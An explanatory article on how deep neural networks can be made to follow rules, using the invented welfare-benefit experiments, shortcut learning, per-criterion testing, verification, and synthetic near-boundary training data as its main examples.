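# Making Deep Neural Networks Follow User-Specified Rules

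## What does it mean for a neural network to follow a rule?

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through many simple arithmetic steps, using numerical settings learned from examples instead of chosen by a programmer. Such networks label photographs, predict when machine parts will wear out and answer questions in text. Their users often have rules that the output should follow, such as a regulation, a law of physics or a company's policy. A network trained in the ordinary way learns such a rule only to the extent that its examples and training encourage it. Researchers have tried several ways to make networks follow rules more closely. Judging whether any of them works requires deciding what "following a rule" means, because the phrase covers at least three different claims.

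### Networks, layers and training

The input to a network is a list of numbers. For an application form these might be an age, a sum of money, and a 1 or 0 for each yes-or-no question. The network passes the list through a series of layers, and "deep" means that there are several. Saha (2025), in *Domain Obedient Deep Learning*, writes the work of one layer as

$$h_l = \sigma(W_l h_{l-1} + b_l)$$

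where $h_{l-1}$ is the list arriving from the layer before, $W_l$ is a table of weights, $b_l$ is a list of offsets and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. A common choice for $\sigma$ replaces every negative number with zero. Without it the whole stack of layers would collapse into one weighted sum, and a weighted sum cannot express, for example, that living near a hospital counts in favour of one applicant and against another.

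The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and the numbers in them are the network's internal features. Some of these features may track something people have a name for, such as "is of pensionable age", and these are called concepts. Ordinary training does not require any concepts to form, because it checks only the final output.

Training needs examples with known answers, called labels, and a loss, which is a number measuring how far the network's outputs are from those labels. Suppose the label is "eligible" and the network outputs a probability $p$ of eligibility. A standard loss is then $-\log p$, which is about 0.1 if $p$ is 0.9 and about 2.3 if $p$ is 0.1. The training program calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. The rule behind the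 labels affects training only through the labels themselves.

A low loss on the training data is little evidence that a network follows a rule, since a large network can fit even random labels. Developers therefore hold back some examples as test data. In a beginners' exercise from Google, a network is finished only when its loss is below 0.2 on both the training and test data. But test data usually come from the same source as the training data, so the test won't reveal a peculiarity that both share.

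### A rule with six criteria

In 1993 Bench-Capon, a researcher in AI and law, invented a welfare benefit in order to find out whether networks can learn legal rules from cases. The benefit pays the expenses of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. A person is eligible if and only if all six of these criteria hold:

1. The person is at least 60 (a woman) or at least 65 (a man).
2. The person has paid at least four of the last five contributions.
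3. The person is the patient's spouse.
4. The person is not absent from the country.
5. The person has capital of no more than £3,000.
6. The person lives under 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, and 50 miles or more away if the patient is an out-patient.

The criteria require a network to compute different kinds of functions. *Arguments, rules and cases in law*, a published description of the resulting datasets, lists them in order of expected difficulty. Marriage and absence are single yes-or-no facts and come first. Next is the capital limit, a simple threshold, and then the contributions, which the network must count regardless of their order. The age criterion follows, with a threshold that depends on the person's sex. The distance criterion comes last because the patient's status reverses its direction.

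Even a rule this small has to be stated carefully. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) gives the rule in words and translates it into logic, but the logical formula excludes a person with exactly £3,000, who qualifies under the paper's wording and under the version above.

Applying this six-line law doesn't require a neural network, but the law is useful to researchers because the right answer is known for every possible applicant. They can train a network on invented cases and measure exactly where it departs from the rule. In practical applications, the rule usually covers only part of the task. Saha gives the example of a network that reads credit card numbers from photographs. Card numbers satisfy a checksum, an arithmetic test that detects simple errors in entering digits. The network must still read the digits from the photograph, but the checksum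 can reveal a misreading and may even determine a digit that is covered.

### Three claims of rising strength

Someone who reports that a network follows the benefit rule may mean any of the following:

1. *Compliance on tested inputs.* For every applicant in some test, the network's answer agrees with the rule.
2. *Compliance on all inputs.* The answer agrees with the rule for every applicant who could be described to the network.
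3. *Deciding by the criteria.* The network also reaches its answer by working out whether each of the six criteria holds, and not by way of something else that gives the same answers.

A network can comply with a rule on every tested input without complying on all inputs or using all of the rule's criteria. Suppose, as an invented example, that the benefit office gives spouses a blue form and everyone else a white one, and that the form's colour is one of the network's inputs. Colour and marriage agree in all the past files, and training produces a network that checks the other five criteria correctly but uses the form's colour instead of the answer about marriage. It makes no mistakes on 1,000 held-back files. Then the patient's sister applies. She meets the other five criteria and has picked up a blue form by accident, so the network approves her, even though the rule requires the applicant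 to be the patient's spouse. The form's colour is a shortcut, a pattern that gives right answers on the usual data but is not the intended rule.

The usual measure of compliance on tested inputs is the compliance rate, the share of those inputs for which the output satisfies the rule. Seo, Arık and colleagues (2021) call this the verification ratio in *Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations*. The rate depends heavily on which inputs the tester chooses. For example, Steging and colleagues let age run from 0 to 100, capital from 0 to £10,000 and distance from 0 to 100 miles. If one draws applicants evenly from those ranges, with even odds on every yes-or-no question, only about 0.27% meet all six criteria, so a network that refused everybody would have a compliance rate of 99.7%. On a test set with equal numbers of eligible and ineligible people, the same network would score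 50%.

Compliance on all inputs is much harder to establish. The benefit rule refers to 12 features, which allow about 52 billion different applicants, and a fast computer could run a small network on each of them. But Bench-Capon also included 52 irrelevant features to see whether the networks would learn to ignore them. In Steging and colleagues' version, each of these features is a whole number from 0 to 100, which raises the number of possible applicants to roughly $10^{115}$. That is too many to test one by one, so establishing compliance requires a mathematical proof.

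Neural network verification is the field that looks for such proofs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verification programs. Each program receives a network, a region of possible inputs and a condition on the outputs. It must either prove that the condition holds throughout the region or find an input there that violates it. The leading programs compute upper and lower bounds on each layer's outputs. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the condition holds, the programs split the problem into smaller parts and compute new bounds for each.

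Most of the contest's problems concern a small neighbourhood around one data point, or only part of the input space. One set requires a property to hold across an entire bounded range of inputs, but its networks, which control machines, have only two to six inputs and between 1,000 and 4,000 weights. The contest also includes an image classifier with 138 million weights, but the only property checked there is whether small changes to particular pictures alter the label. Even small neighbourhoods can take a long time to check. The program that won in 2026 tried to check 60,000 of them on six image classifiers, and 2,994 of the checks were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds each.

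*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) studies the problem of deciding whether given rules hold for a network over large parts of its input space, along with related problems, and proves most of them co-NP-complete. For co-NP-complete problems, a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly, but no known method can confirm in reasonable time, for every network, that none exists.

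A proof about a network's outputs would not show how the network arrives at them. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. The network turns the camera image into concepts, and a fixed piece of logic turns the concepts into "stop" or "go". If the training labels cover only the final action, the network may register pedestrians as red lights and still stop correctly every time. The paper calls this a reasoning shortcut. If the rule later changes to let the car proceed in an emergency when no pedestrian is on the road, a car with this shortcut will drive at pedestrians in an emergency.

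The benefit rule allows the same confusion. Marriage and presence in the country play the same role in it, since both are required. If a network's "spouse" feature tracked presence and its "present" feature tracked marriage, the network would still give the right answer for every possible applicant. But a refusal letter based on those features would state the wrong reason. If the government abolished the presence requirement and the office switched off the "present" feature, the network would stop checking whether people were married.

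### Kinds of rule

The benefit rule specifies the answer for every input. Most rules allow more than one answer for some inputs, and they differ in what one must examine to check them.

Some rules constrain only a network's outputs. Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints*, give the example of an image classifier that must never label something a shark without also labelling it a fish, and must never label it both shark and trout. Compliance can be checked without looking at the image, so a network can comply without being accurate. For example, a network that labels every photograph "trout" and "fish" breaks neither rule. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a network satisfies "if P then Q" by always denying P. A compliance rate for such a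 rule therefore means little without the network's accuracy.

Other rules relate outputs to inputs, such as the benefit rule and the requirement that a score must not fall as age rises. In symbols, if two applicants differ only in age and $x_1 < x_2$, then $f(x_1) \le f(x_2)$. Checking this requires comparing pairs of inputs, since no single score can violate it. The benefit rule meets this requirement for age, because no one loses the benefit by growing older, but it does not meet the equivalent requirement for distance. In a physical example from Seo and colleagues, the predicted energy of a double pendulum with friction must not increase over time. According to Giunchiglia and colleagues, rules linking inputs to outputs were the first kind that researchers built into networks, at a time when many classifiers were still written by hand and such rules were plentiful.

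A rule may also limit which features may affect a network's output. For example, a lender might forbid its network to use an applicant's surname. This can be partly tested by changing only the surname and checking that the output stays the same. But the test doesn't detect whether the network gets the same information from a permitted feature that correlates with the surname, as the colour of the form correlated with marriage.

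Finally, a rule can be an instruction in words, such as the European Union's legal requirement that a chatbot disclose that it is not human when someone asks. Ladner and colleagues include a set of problems based on this duty, which shows how much translation a verbal rule needs before anyone can prove anything about it. The designers collected sentences, generated paraphrases of each, and used a language model to convert every sentence into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around each sentence and its paraphrases in that 30-dimensional space. The task is to prove that a small network puts every point of the box in the same class as the original sentence. The proof covers only the box, and no analysis of the network can show whether the box contains all the ways a person might ask the question.

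### Soft and hard constraints

A soft constraint is a rule that training encourages a network to satisfy but does not guarantee, whereas a hard constraint holds for every input because of how the network is built. *Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks* (Márquez-Neila, Salzmann and Fua, 2017) describes soft constraints as the usual practice, with developers adding terms to the loss that grow when the output breaks the rule. Marconato and colleagues explain that such methods cannot guarantee compliance because the added term shapes the weights during training but is not used when the finished network computes an answer. The network might still break the rule on new inputs, even if the term reached zero on its training data.

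To make a constraint hard, developers can give the network a final layer that cannot produce a forbidden output. *Casper* (2026) is an attempt at such a layer that fits on top of any network and needs no engineering beyond a statement of the constraints. "Soft" and "hard" refer to how a constraint is enforced, not how often the network complies, so a network with a soft constraint may well reach 100% compliance on a test. A hard constraint's guarantee covers only what the final layer receives. If the earlier layers of the driving network fail to detect a pedestrian, a final layer that forces "stop" whenever the pedestrian feature is on will still allow "go".

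### Where a rule can enter

There are five places at which a developer can bring a rule to bear. One is the data. The office in the invented case could add files of people like the sister, who fail exactly one criterion and meet all the others, so that the colour of the form no longer predicts the answer. Another is the loss. Seo and colleagues write the conventional version as

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{rule}}$$

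where $L_{\text{task}}$ measures errors on the labels, $L_{\text{rule}}$ measures violations of the rule, and $\lambda$ sets how much the violations weigh. For the rule about age and scores, $L_{\text{rule}}$ could be the amount by which an older applicant's score falls below that of an otherwise identical younger one.

A developer can also work on the inner layers, for instance by forcing all information through six units and training each unit to represent one criterion. At the output layer, a fixed operation could set the score to zero whenever the stated capital exceeds £3,000, so that such an applicant could not be approved whatever the network's weights. Finally, a developer can give the six criteria as sentences to a language model, a network trained to continue passages of text, either in the instructions that accompany a question or in the documents it trains on.

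## Can a network be accurate and still ignore the rule?

A network can answer 99 out of 100 cases correctly while ignoring some of the rule's criteria. The clearest evidence comes from the invented welfare benefit, because researchers can test each of its criteria separately.

### The 1993 experiment

Bench-Capon's *Neural Networks and Open Texture* (1993) examined whether networks could handle legal terms whose application to new cases is partly unsettled. Supporters of the idea believed that a network could learn to classify such cases from past decisions alone, and that people could then inspect it to find acceptable grounds for its answers. Nobody could check those grounds in a poorly understood area of real law, so Bench-Capon invented a rule and gave the networks only cases and answers.

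The training set had 2,400 cases, half of them eligible. For each of the six criteria, a program made 200 of the 1,200 ineligible cases fail that criterion and drew all their other values at random. Cases produced this way are called "ordinary" below. Each case had 64 inputs, including the 52 irrelevant ones. One network had a single hidden layer of 12 units, another had two hidden layers of 24 and 6, and the third had three of 24, 10 and 3. Each network had one output, with 1 meaning eligible and 0 ineligible.

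On 2,000 new ordinary cases, the three networks were right 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of the time. Bench-Capon then took applicants who met the other five criteria and varied their age from 0 to 100 in steps of five, for each sex. A network that had learned the age criterion would output 0 below the threshold and 1 from there on. The networks with one and two hidden layers gave outputs close to 1 at every age, so they would have approved a five-year-old who met the other criteria. The network with three hidden layers, the least accurate of the three, did respond to age and sex, but its thresholds were far too low and differed by 15 years between men and women instead of five. None of the networks responded to distance and patient status, and all three treated that criterion as met.

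### Why four criteria were enough

Bench-Capon explained the high scores with some arithmetic. Suppose a network checks only whether the applicant is the patient's spouse and assumes that everything else is in order. It catches the 200 cases made to fail that criterion. If random values fail any given criterion half the time, it also catches half of the other 1,000, because those applicants happen not to be spouses either. In general, a network that checks $k$ of the six criteria misses

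$$\frac{200\,(6-k)}{2^k}$$

of the 1,200 ineligible cases. That is 500 for one criterion, 200 for two, 75 for three and only 25 for four. Such a network also approves every eligible applicant, so with four criteria it classifies 2,375 of the 2,400 cases correctly. Bench-Capon gives this as 98.95%, which is very close to what the networks achieved.

This happens because ineligible applicants in these data usually fail for several reasons at once, 4.1 on average according to Steging and colleagues. The assumption of one half understates the effect, because in the ranges they used, a random applicant has a 19% chance of having paid enough contributions and a 30% chance of having little enough capital. A case made to fail on age or distance therefore meets the criteria on marriage, presence, contributions and capital only about 1.4% of the time. A network that checked those four perfectly but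 ignored age and distance would score about 99.8% on ordinary cases.

To test the explanation, Bench-Capon generated near-miss cases, in which every ineligible applicant fails exactly one criterion. Accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%. A network that had fully learned four criteria and ignored the other two would have scored 83%, so these networks had not fully learned even the easier four.

Bench-Capon also trained new networks on near-miss cases. The one with three hidden layers never got much above 80%. The other two scored about 98% on new near-miss cases and 99% on ordinary ones, and they now responded to all the criteria. But they still approved women from about 45 and men from about 50, both 15 years too early, and out-patients from about 40 miles instead of 50. Even on near-miss cases, the mistake about age barely lowers accuracy. People who fail on age alone make up a twelfth of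 the test set, and if ages are evenly spread, roughly a quarter of them fall within those 15 years, so the misplaced threshold lowers accuracy by only about two percentage points.

Bench-Capon thought that people with no chance of qualifying would seldom apply, so the files of a real benefit office might look more like the near-miss cases than the ordinary ones, with most refused applicants failing only one or two criteria. This assumes that claimants understand the rule. Someone who does not know the rule cannot tell whether their data is of this kind.

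### The replication

In 2021 Steging and colleagues repeated the experiment with modern software, partly to find out whether the networks had been trained on too little data. They used the same layer sizes and added training sets of 50,000 cases. For each setting, they generated new data, trained the network and tested it 50 times.

They also built two test sets in which only one criterion decides the correct answer. In the age test, every applicant meets the other five criteria, and the set covers every combination of sex and age, with ages in five-year steps. The distance test does the same for distance and patient status. A network that approved everybody would score 42.5% on the age test and 50% on the distance test.

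The table gives the average accuracies that Steging and colleagues report for networks with one hidden layer. The second column uses their ranges to estimate how many ineligible training cases meet the four other criteria, leaving only age or distance to explain the refusal.

| Training set | Refusals due only to age or distance | Ordinary test | Near-miss test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
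| 2,400 ordinary cases | about 6 | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000 ordinary cases | about 120 | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 2,400 near-miss cases | 400 | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 near-miss cases | about 8,300 | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

After training on 2,400 ordinary cases, the networks did no better on the distance test than a program that approves everyone. The score varied by only about 0.1 percentage points between runs, so a few bad runs don't explain the result. Training on twenty times as many ordinary cases improved the score somewhat. Near-miss cases helped far more. With 50,000 of them, the networks' output switched at 60 for women and 65 for men, as the rule requires.

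A developer who looked only at the ordinary test would have picked the wrong network. At both sizes, the networks trained on near-miss cases follow the rule much better than those trained on ordinary cases, but score lower on that test.

Extra layers did not solve the problem. With 2,400 near-miss cases, networks with three hidden layers averaged only 74.6% on the distance test, and their scores varied widely between runs. Yet small networks could learn the age and distance criteria. When Steging and colleagues tried a simplified benefit with only those two criteria and no irrelevant inputs, networks with one hidden layer, trained on 50,000 ordinary cases, scored 99.7% on the age test and 97.8% on the distance test. In the full version, four other criteria already explained nearly all the refusals, so learning the remaining two could improve accuracy on the training cases only slightly.

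The dedicated tests can also miss errors. They use steps of five, so a network that approved women from 56 and men from 61 would still score 100% on the age test.

### Why more data of the same kind may not help

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many different network failures come from shortcuts. In their simplest example, a network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes appeared in other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned positions rather than shapes.

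A network can classify the original pictures correctly in at least three ways. It can use the shape, the position or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. Testing it on more pictures of the same kind cannot show which one it uses, because all three give the right answers. To rule one out, the tester must break the link between the features, for example by varying the size of the shapes.

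The same reasoning applies to training. If a shortcut gives the right answer in every case the source can produce, as the colour of the form did in the benefit office, another million cases from that source will contain no evidence against it. Geirhos and colleagues note that very large datasets still contain many such regularities. For example, cows usually stand on grass in large collections of photographs as well as small ones. In another of their examples, a network appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but performed much worse on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied on pneumonia being more common at some hospitals than others.

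The shortcut in the benefit data differs slightly because it occasionally fails. Ignoring age and distance gives the wrong answer in roughly one ordinary case in 400, which probably explains why 50,000 ordinary cases helped a little. But 2,400 near-miss cases contain more than three times as many refusals that only age or distance can explain, and the networks trained on them did much better on both dedicated tests. The number of cases that conflict with the shortcut seems to matter more than the total number of cases.

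### A real law

Steging and colleagues ran a similar experiment on articles 6:162 and 6:163 of the Dutch civil code, which set out when a person must repair damage caused by a wrongful act. Their version has five criteria and ten yes-or-no inputs, so only 1,024 cases are possible, and the duty to repair exists in 112 of them. One criterion, imputability, holds if the person was at fault or if the law or common opinion makes the person answerable for the act.

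With 5,000 training cases, the networks were almost perfect on every test, but a sample of that size includes most of the 1,024 possibilities. Steging and colleagues say that a lookup table would probably do as well if all the cases were available, so they also trained networks on 500 cases, which covered about 35% of the possibilities. These networks scored between 98% and 99% on ordinary cases and between 91% and 94% on a dedicated test of imputability.

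The second score is worse than it looks because imputability is missing in only 16 of the imputability test's 128 cases. A network that always treated imputability as present would score 87.5%. Steging and colleagues conclude that the networks "largely ignored" imputability. In support, they state that networks with three hidden layers wrongly predicted a duty to repair in 87.5% of the cases without imputability.

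That figure does not fit the reported accuracies of 91% to 94%. An error rate of 87.5% on 16 cases means 14 errors, and 14 errors in 128 cases mean an accuracy of 89%. For the networks with three hidden layers, the reported accuracy of 91.45% implies about 11 errors, or 68% of the 16 cases. The 87.5% is the networks' average output on those cases, which Steging and colleagues interpret as an error rate. This does not resolve the conflict, because if 68% of the outputs were above 0.5 and the rest below it, the average could not exceed 0.84. For the networks with two hidden layers, the accuracies imply an error rate of at most 45% on the 16 cases. The networks did neglect imputability more than the ordinary test showed, but "largely ignored" is too strong for those with two hidden layers.

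The cause is similar to the one for the welfare benefit. Of the 912 possible cases without a duty to repair, only 16 lack imputability but meet every other condition. Half of the 500 training cases involved no duty, so on average about four of them could show that imputability matters by itself. A network that ignored imputability would lose less than one percentage point of accuracy on the ordinary test.

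### Testing one criterion at a time

From these experiments Steging and colleagues derive a method that applies to any kind of trained system:

1. Measure the system's accuracy in the ordinary way, and continue only if it is high enough for the purpose.
2. Use expert knowledge of the subject to design dedicated test sets, each aimed at one part of the rule.
3. Judge the system by its accuracy and its individual outputs on those sets.

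They compare this to unit testing, where programmers check each component of a program against cases with known answers. To test the capital limit, for example, one would vary only the capital of applicants who meet the other five criteria. The method doesn't require access to the network's internals, but it does require someone who already knows the criteria. Bench-Capon made the same point about the 1993 networks, whose raw weights didn't show that the applicant's sex mattered more than some of the irrelevant inputs.

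Dedicated tests also check only outputs. A network whose internal "spouse" and "present" features were swapped, as described earlier, would pass all six tests for the benefit rule. Passing a dedicated test therefore shows only that a network complies on the inputs tested, although failing one does show that it has not learned the criterion.

In a fuller version of the method, the fourth step is to retrain the network on data designed to correct the weaknesses found. In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (2023), Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied this version to artificial cases about the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Each case had 32 yes-or-no facts, and the correct verdict was "violation" only if five legal issues were all true. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, scaled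 so that 100 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than chance.

Networks trained on 5,000 ordinary cases scored 99.5 on the ordinary test. On the dedicated tests, they scored between 99.8 and 100 for the three simpler issues, but 93.1 and 94.9 for the two complex ones. Networks trained on 5,000 near-miss cases scored 98.3 and 99.1 on the complex issues, and 99.9 on the ordinary test. Near-miss training still gave better scores on the dedicated tests when the researchers corrupted the training data, until about 40% of the facts were wrong.

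In this study, scores rose on both the dedicated tests and the ordinary one as the ordinary training set grew from 10 to 40,000 cases, though training on near-miss cases remained better throughout. A larger ordinary dataset may therefore teach a rule reasonably well if it contains enough cases in which each part of the rule decides the answer, but its size alone does not show whether it contains them.

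### Do explanation tools reveal the problem?

Software that estimates how much each input contributed to a network's answer might remove the need to design tests for every criterion. Bench-Capon tried an early version by training a network in reverse, with eligibility as the input and the 64 features as outputs. An output far from 0.5 meant that a feature was linked to eligibility. Marriage came out at 0.995, but two irrelevant features ranked above sex. Distance and patient status stayed near 0.5 because whether either counts for or against an applicant depends on the other.

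SHAP and LIME are two widely used modern tools for this purpose. LIME makes many small changes to one case, records the network's outputs, and fits a simple weighted sum that imitates the network near that case. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. For a case with $n$ features, the contribution of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

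where $N$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the network's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. Imagine revealing an applicant's details one at a time and noting how much the expected output moves when age appears. The contribution of age is the average of that movement over all the orders in which one could reveal the details.

In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied both tools to networks trained on the welfare benefit. They already knew these networks' faults from the dedicated tests. They averaged the SHAP values over 500 ordinary cases and checked that LIME gave compatible results on fewer cases.

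SHAP revealed the problem in the networks trained on 2,400 ordinary cases. Sex and patient status were missing from the 20 most influential features, and distance had about as much influence as the irrelevant inputs. In the networks trained on 50,000 ordinary cases, distance and patient status ranked high and the irrelevant features ranked low, as one would expect of networks that follow the rule. Yet those networks scored only 64% on the distance test and 60% on the age test.

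The tools missed the fault because they measure how much an output depends on a feature, and a network can depend on the right feature in the wrong way. A network that approved in-patients up to 80 miles from the hospital, instead of under 50, would still depend heavily on distance. Low influence is also hard to interpret without knowing the rule. Sex correctly had little influence even in the better networks, since it matters only for people aged 60 to 64, but only someone who knows the rule can tell that this is harmless and the low influence of distance is not. That person could write a dedicated test instead. SHAP and LIME can reveal that a network neglects a criterion, but a plausible list of influential features is not evidence that the network applies the criteria correctly.

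### Rules in images

The benefit cases are short lists of facts, and the networks were tiny. In *VALUED*, Saha, Saha and Garain (2024) studied larger networks that read the position on a chessboard from a picture. They rendered positions from real online games as more than 200,000 images of a three-dimensional board, seen from varying angles. For each of the 64 squares, the network must identify the piece or report that the square is empty.

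Every real position obeys certain rules, so every training label did too. The researchers chose eight that a computer can check quickly. For each colour:

- There is exactly one king.
- There are at most 16 pieces, including at most eight pawns.
- No pawn stands on the first or last row.
- If all eight pawns remain, there are no more queens, rooks, bishops or knights than at the start of the game, and if there are two bishops they stand on squares of different colours.
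- If pawns are missing, the number of extra pieces does not exceed the number of missing pawns.

The remaining rule forbids the two kings from standing on adjacent squares. Passing all eight checks does not prove that a position could arise in a game. For example, Saha mentions that the two kings cannot be in check at the same time, and the eight checks do not cover this.

The researchers started with six image networks, published between 2015 and 2021 and already trained on ordinary photographs, and trained them further on the chess images. The F1 score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the network identified the pieces. It falls when the network misses a piece or reports one that isn't there.

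| Network | Boards read without any error | F1 score | Boards that break a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-tiny | 80.3% | 0.984 | 5.2% |
| ResNet101 | 60.4% | 0.966 | 11.1% |
| ResNet50 | 56.3% | 0.959 | 12.8% |
| ViT-L/32 | 32.2% | 0.907 | 24.0% |
| VGG-16 | 26.3% | 0.880 | 28.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 25.9% | 0.875 | 30.8% |

ViT-B/16 has an F1 score of 0.875, but almost a third of the boards it predicts are impossible. A chess-playing robot would have to discard them. If each discarded board counts as a failure, the F1 score drops to 0.635 for ViT-B/16 and to 0.938 for Swin-tiny.

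No network put a pawn on the first or last row. The networks also seldom broke the limit of 16 pieces or the rule about extra pieces and missing pawns. They broke the other five rules much more often. Those rules cover the single king, adjacent kings, the limit of eight pawns, the numbers of other pieces when all the pawns remain, and the colours of the bishops' squares. Rules about location had a slightly higher violation rate than rules about counting, but the difference was small compared with the variation in the results. Both comparisons allow for how often random guesses would break each rule.

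One likely reason for the pattern is that the networks classify each of the board's 64 squares separately. The rule against pawns on the end rows applies to one square at a time, and no training label showed a pawn there, so a network can learn the rule separately for each of those squares. But the rule requiring exactly one king depends on the whole board, and misreading a single queen as a king is enough to break it.

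The networks that read the boards more accurately also broke fewer rules, but this does not show that they had learned the rules, because a board read without error cannot break one. Among boards read with at least one error, 26% of Swin-tiny's and 42% of ViT-B/16's broke a rule. But the less accurate network probably made more errors on each board, and every error is another chance to break a rule. Saha and colleagues leave open whether the better networks had learned anything about the rules or had only become better at recognising pieces.

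## Does training on synthetic cases near the rule's boundary teach the rule?

Training on near-miss cases corrected most of the benefit networks' mistakes about age and distance. Anyone who can write a rule as a program can generate any number of these cases, because the program gives the right answer for each invented applicant. Networks trained this way usually follow the rule much better on new cases from the same generator. It is less certain that they do better on real cases, where some studies found no improvement.

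### The procedure

The method begins with key examples, which are inputs at or near the point where the rule changes its answer. A developer then works through these steps:

1. Choose key examples for every criterion. For the capital limit, one would be an otherwise eligible person with exactly £3,000.
2. Make new cases around each key example, either by changing one feature at a time or by drawing several features from a narrow range around it.
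3. Label each new case by running the rule on it.
4. Discard cases that could not occur.
5. Mix the remaining cases with real data.
6. Retrain the network on the mixture.
7. Test it on dedicated test sets, on ordinary cases and, if possible, on real cases from another source.

### What random sampling misses

As noted earlier, about 0.27% of applicants drawn evenly from the feature ranges are eligible. Let $p_i$ be the chance that a random applicant meets criterion $i$. No two criteria share a feature, so their chances multiply. To find the share of applicants who fail criterion $i$ and meet the other five, one replaces $p_i$ with $1-p_i$ in the product:

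$$P(\text{fails only } i) = P(\text{eligible}) \times \frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

The table applies this formula to the ranges that Steging and colleagues used.

| Criterion | Chance of meeting it | Applicants who fail only this | Expected number in 2,400 random applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 38% | 0.44% | 10 |
| Contributions | 19% | 1.16% | 28 |
| Marriage | 50% | 0.27% | 6 |
| Presence | 50% | 0.27% | 6 |
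| Capital | 30% | 0.63% | 15 |
| Distance | 50% | 0.27% | 6 |

Together, the six kinds of near-miss cases make up about 3% of applicants. The remaining 97% fail at least two criteria, so none of them can show that a particular criterion matters by itself.

Training on equal numbers of eligible and ineligible people doesn't solve this problem. Half the people in the replication's ordinary training sets were eligible, but a set of 2,400 contained on average only about one person who failed on distance alone.

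A well-chosen key example is more efficient still. One such example is a woman of exactly 60 who has paid four contributions, is in the country, has £3,000 in capital and is the spouse of an in-patient 49 miles from her home. She is eligible, but changing any of 11 of her 12 relevant features by the smallest possible step makes her ineligible. The twelfth is the contribution she missed, and paying it would leave her eligible. A man of 80 with five contributions, no capital and a home ten miles from an in-patient is a poor starting point because only three such changes would make him ineligible: ending the marriage, leaving the country or making the patient an out-patient.

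To teach the distance criterion, a developer could take the woman's file and try every whole number of miles from 0 to 100 for both kinds of patient. This gives 202 cases, 101 of which fail on distance alone. Random sampling would take about 38,000 applicants to find that many. The developer would then repeat this with other key examples, so that the network does not tie the criterion to one woman's circumstances.

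Sampling near the boundary also helps the network locate thresholds. Of 200 random applicants who fail only on age, about 16 are within five years of the limit. Having so few cases near the limit may help explain why the 1993 networks still approved people 15 years too early after near-miss training. A developer could draw most ages from those five years but keep some younger applicants so that the network also learns to reject them.

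### A test on written rules

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?*, tested a similar procedure on rules in text. Their model, adapted from a language model with four billion weights, reads a policy and a situation and picks an action from a menu. They trained it on pairs of situations that differ in one condition, and a program applied the rule to label them. In one pair, the policy is to release a payment unless the request is past a deadline, and the two situations differ only in the sentence about the deadline.

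Before this training, the model chose correctly in both situations for 30% of 150 new pairs. Afterwards, it did so for 98.7%. A version that received the same amount of training on unrelated data stayed at 29%. On new rules that combined an exception with a threshold, accuracy rose from 42% to 73%.

The improvement did not clearly carry over to rules written by people. On 36 short questions about insurance, policies and contracts, the model answered 18 correctly both before and after the training. On 29 harder questions, the number of correct answers rose from 12 to 14, which is too small a change to mean much. A slower version of the model, which reads each possible action together with the rule, answered 31 of the short questions correctly, so most of them were answerable.

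Even the result on synthetic rules has more than one explanation. The cases in each pair share a rule but differ in their facts, so the model may have learned which kinds of fact usually change the answer, without reading the rule closely. Rajput and colleagues say the decisive test would keep the facts fixed and change only the rule, but they have not yet run it.

*Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) has a similar limitation. All its accuracy figures come from an invented screening task, in which the same generator produces the training and test cases and concentrates them near the decision boundary. Real records come in small batches and depend on conditions that the encoding omits, so the paper doesn't claim that its results transfer to them.

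### Keeping invented cases realistic

To make synthetic cases resemble real ones, *TUTOR* (Hassantabar, Terway and Jha, 2020) estimates how the features in a table of real data, such as medical measurements, vary together, and draws new cases from that estimate. It then predicts each categorical feature, such as a diagnosis, from the numerical ones, and discards the case if the prediction and the synthetic value disagree. For example, it should reject a patient labeled diabetic whose blood glucose is too low for that diagnosis.

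TUTOR labels the remaining cases with decision rules from a random forest, a collection of decision trees whose predictions are combined. One training scheme trains a network on the synthetic cases and then on the real ones. The other trains a separate network on each kind of data and combines their outputs with extra layers. On nine datasets, the best combination of sampling method and training scheme raised accuracy by 1.0 to 6.2 percentage points over training on real data alone.

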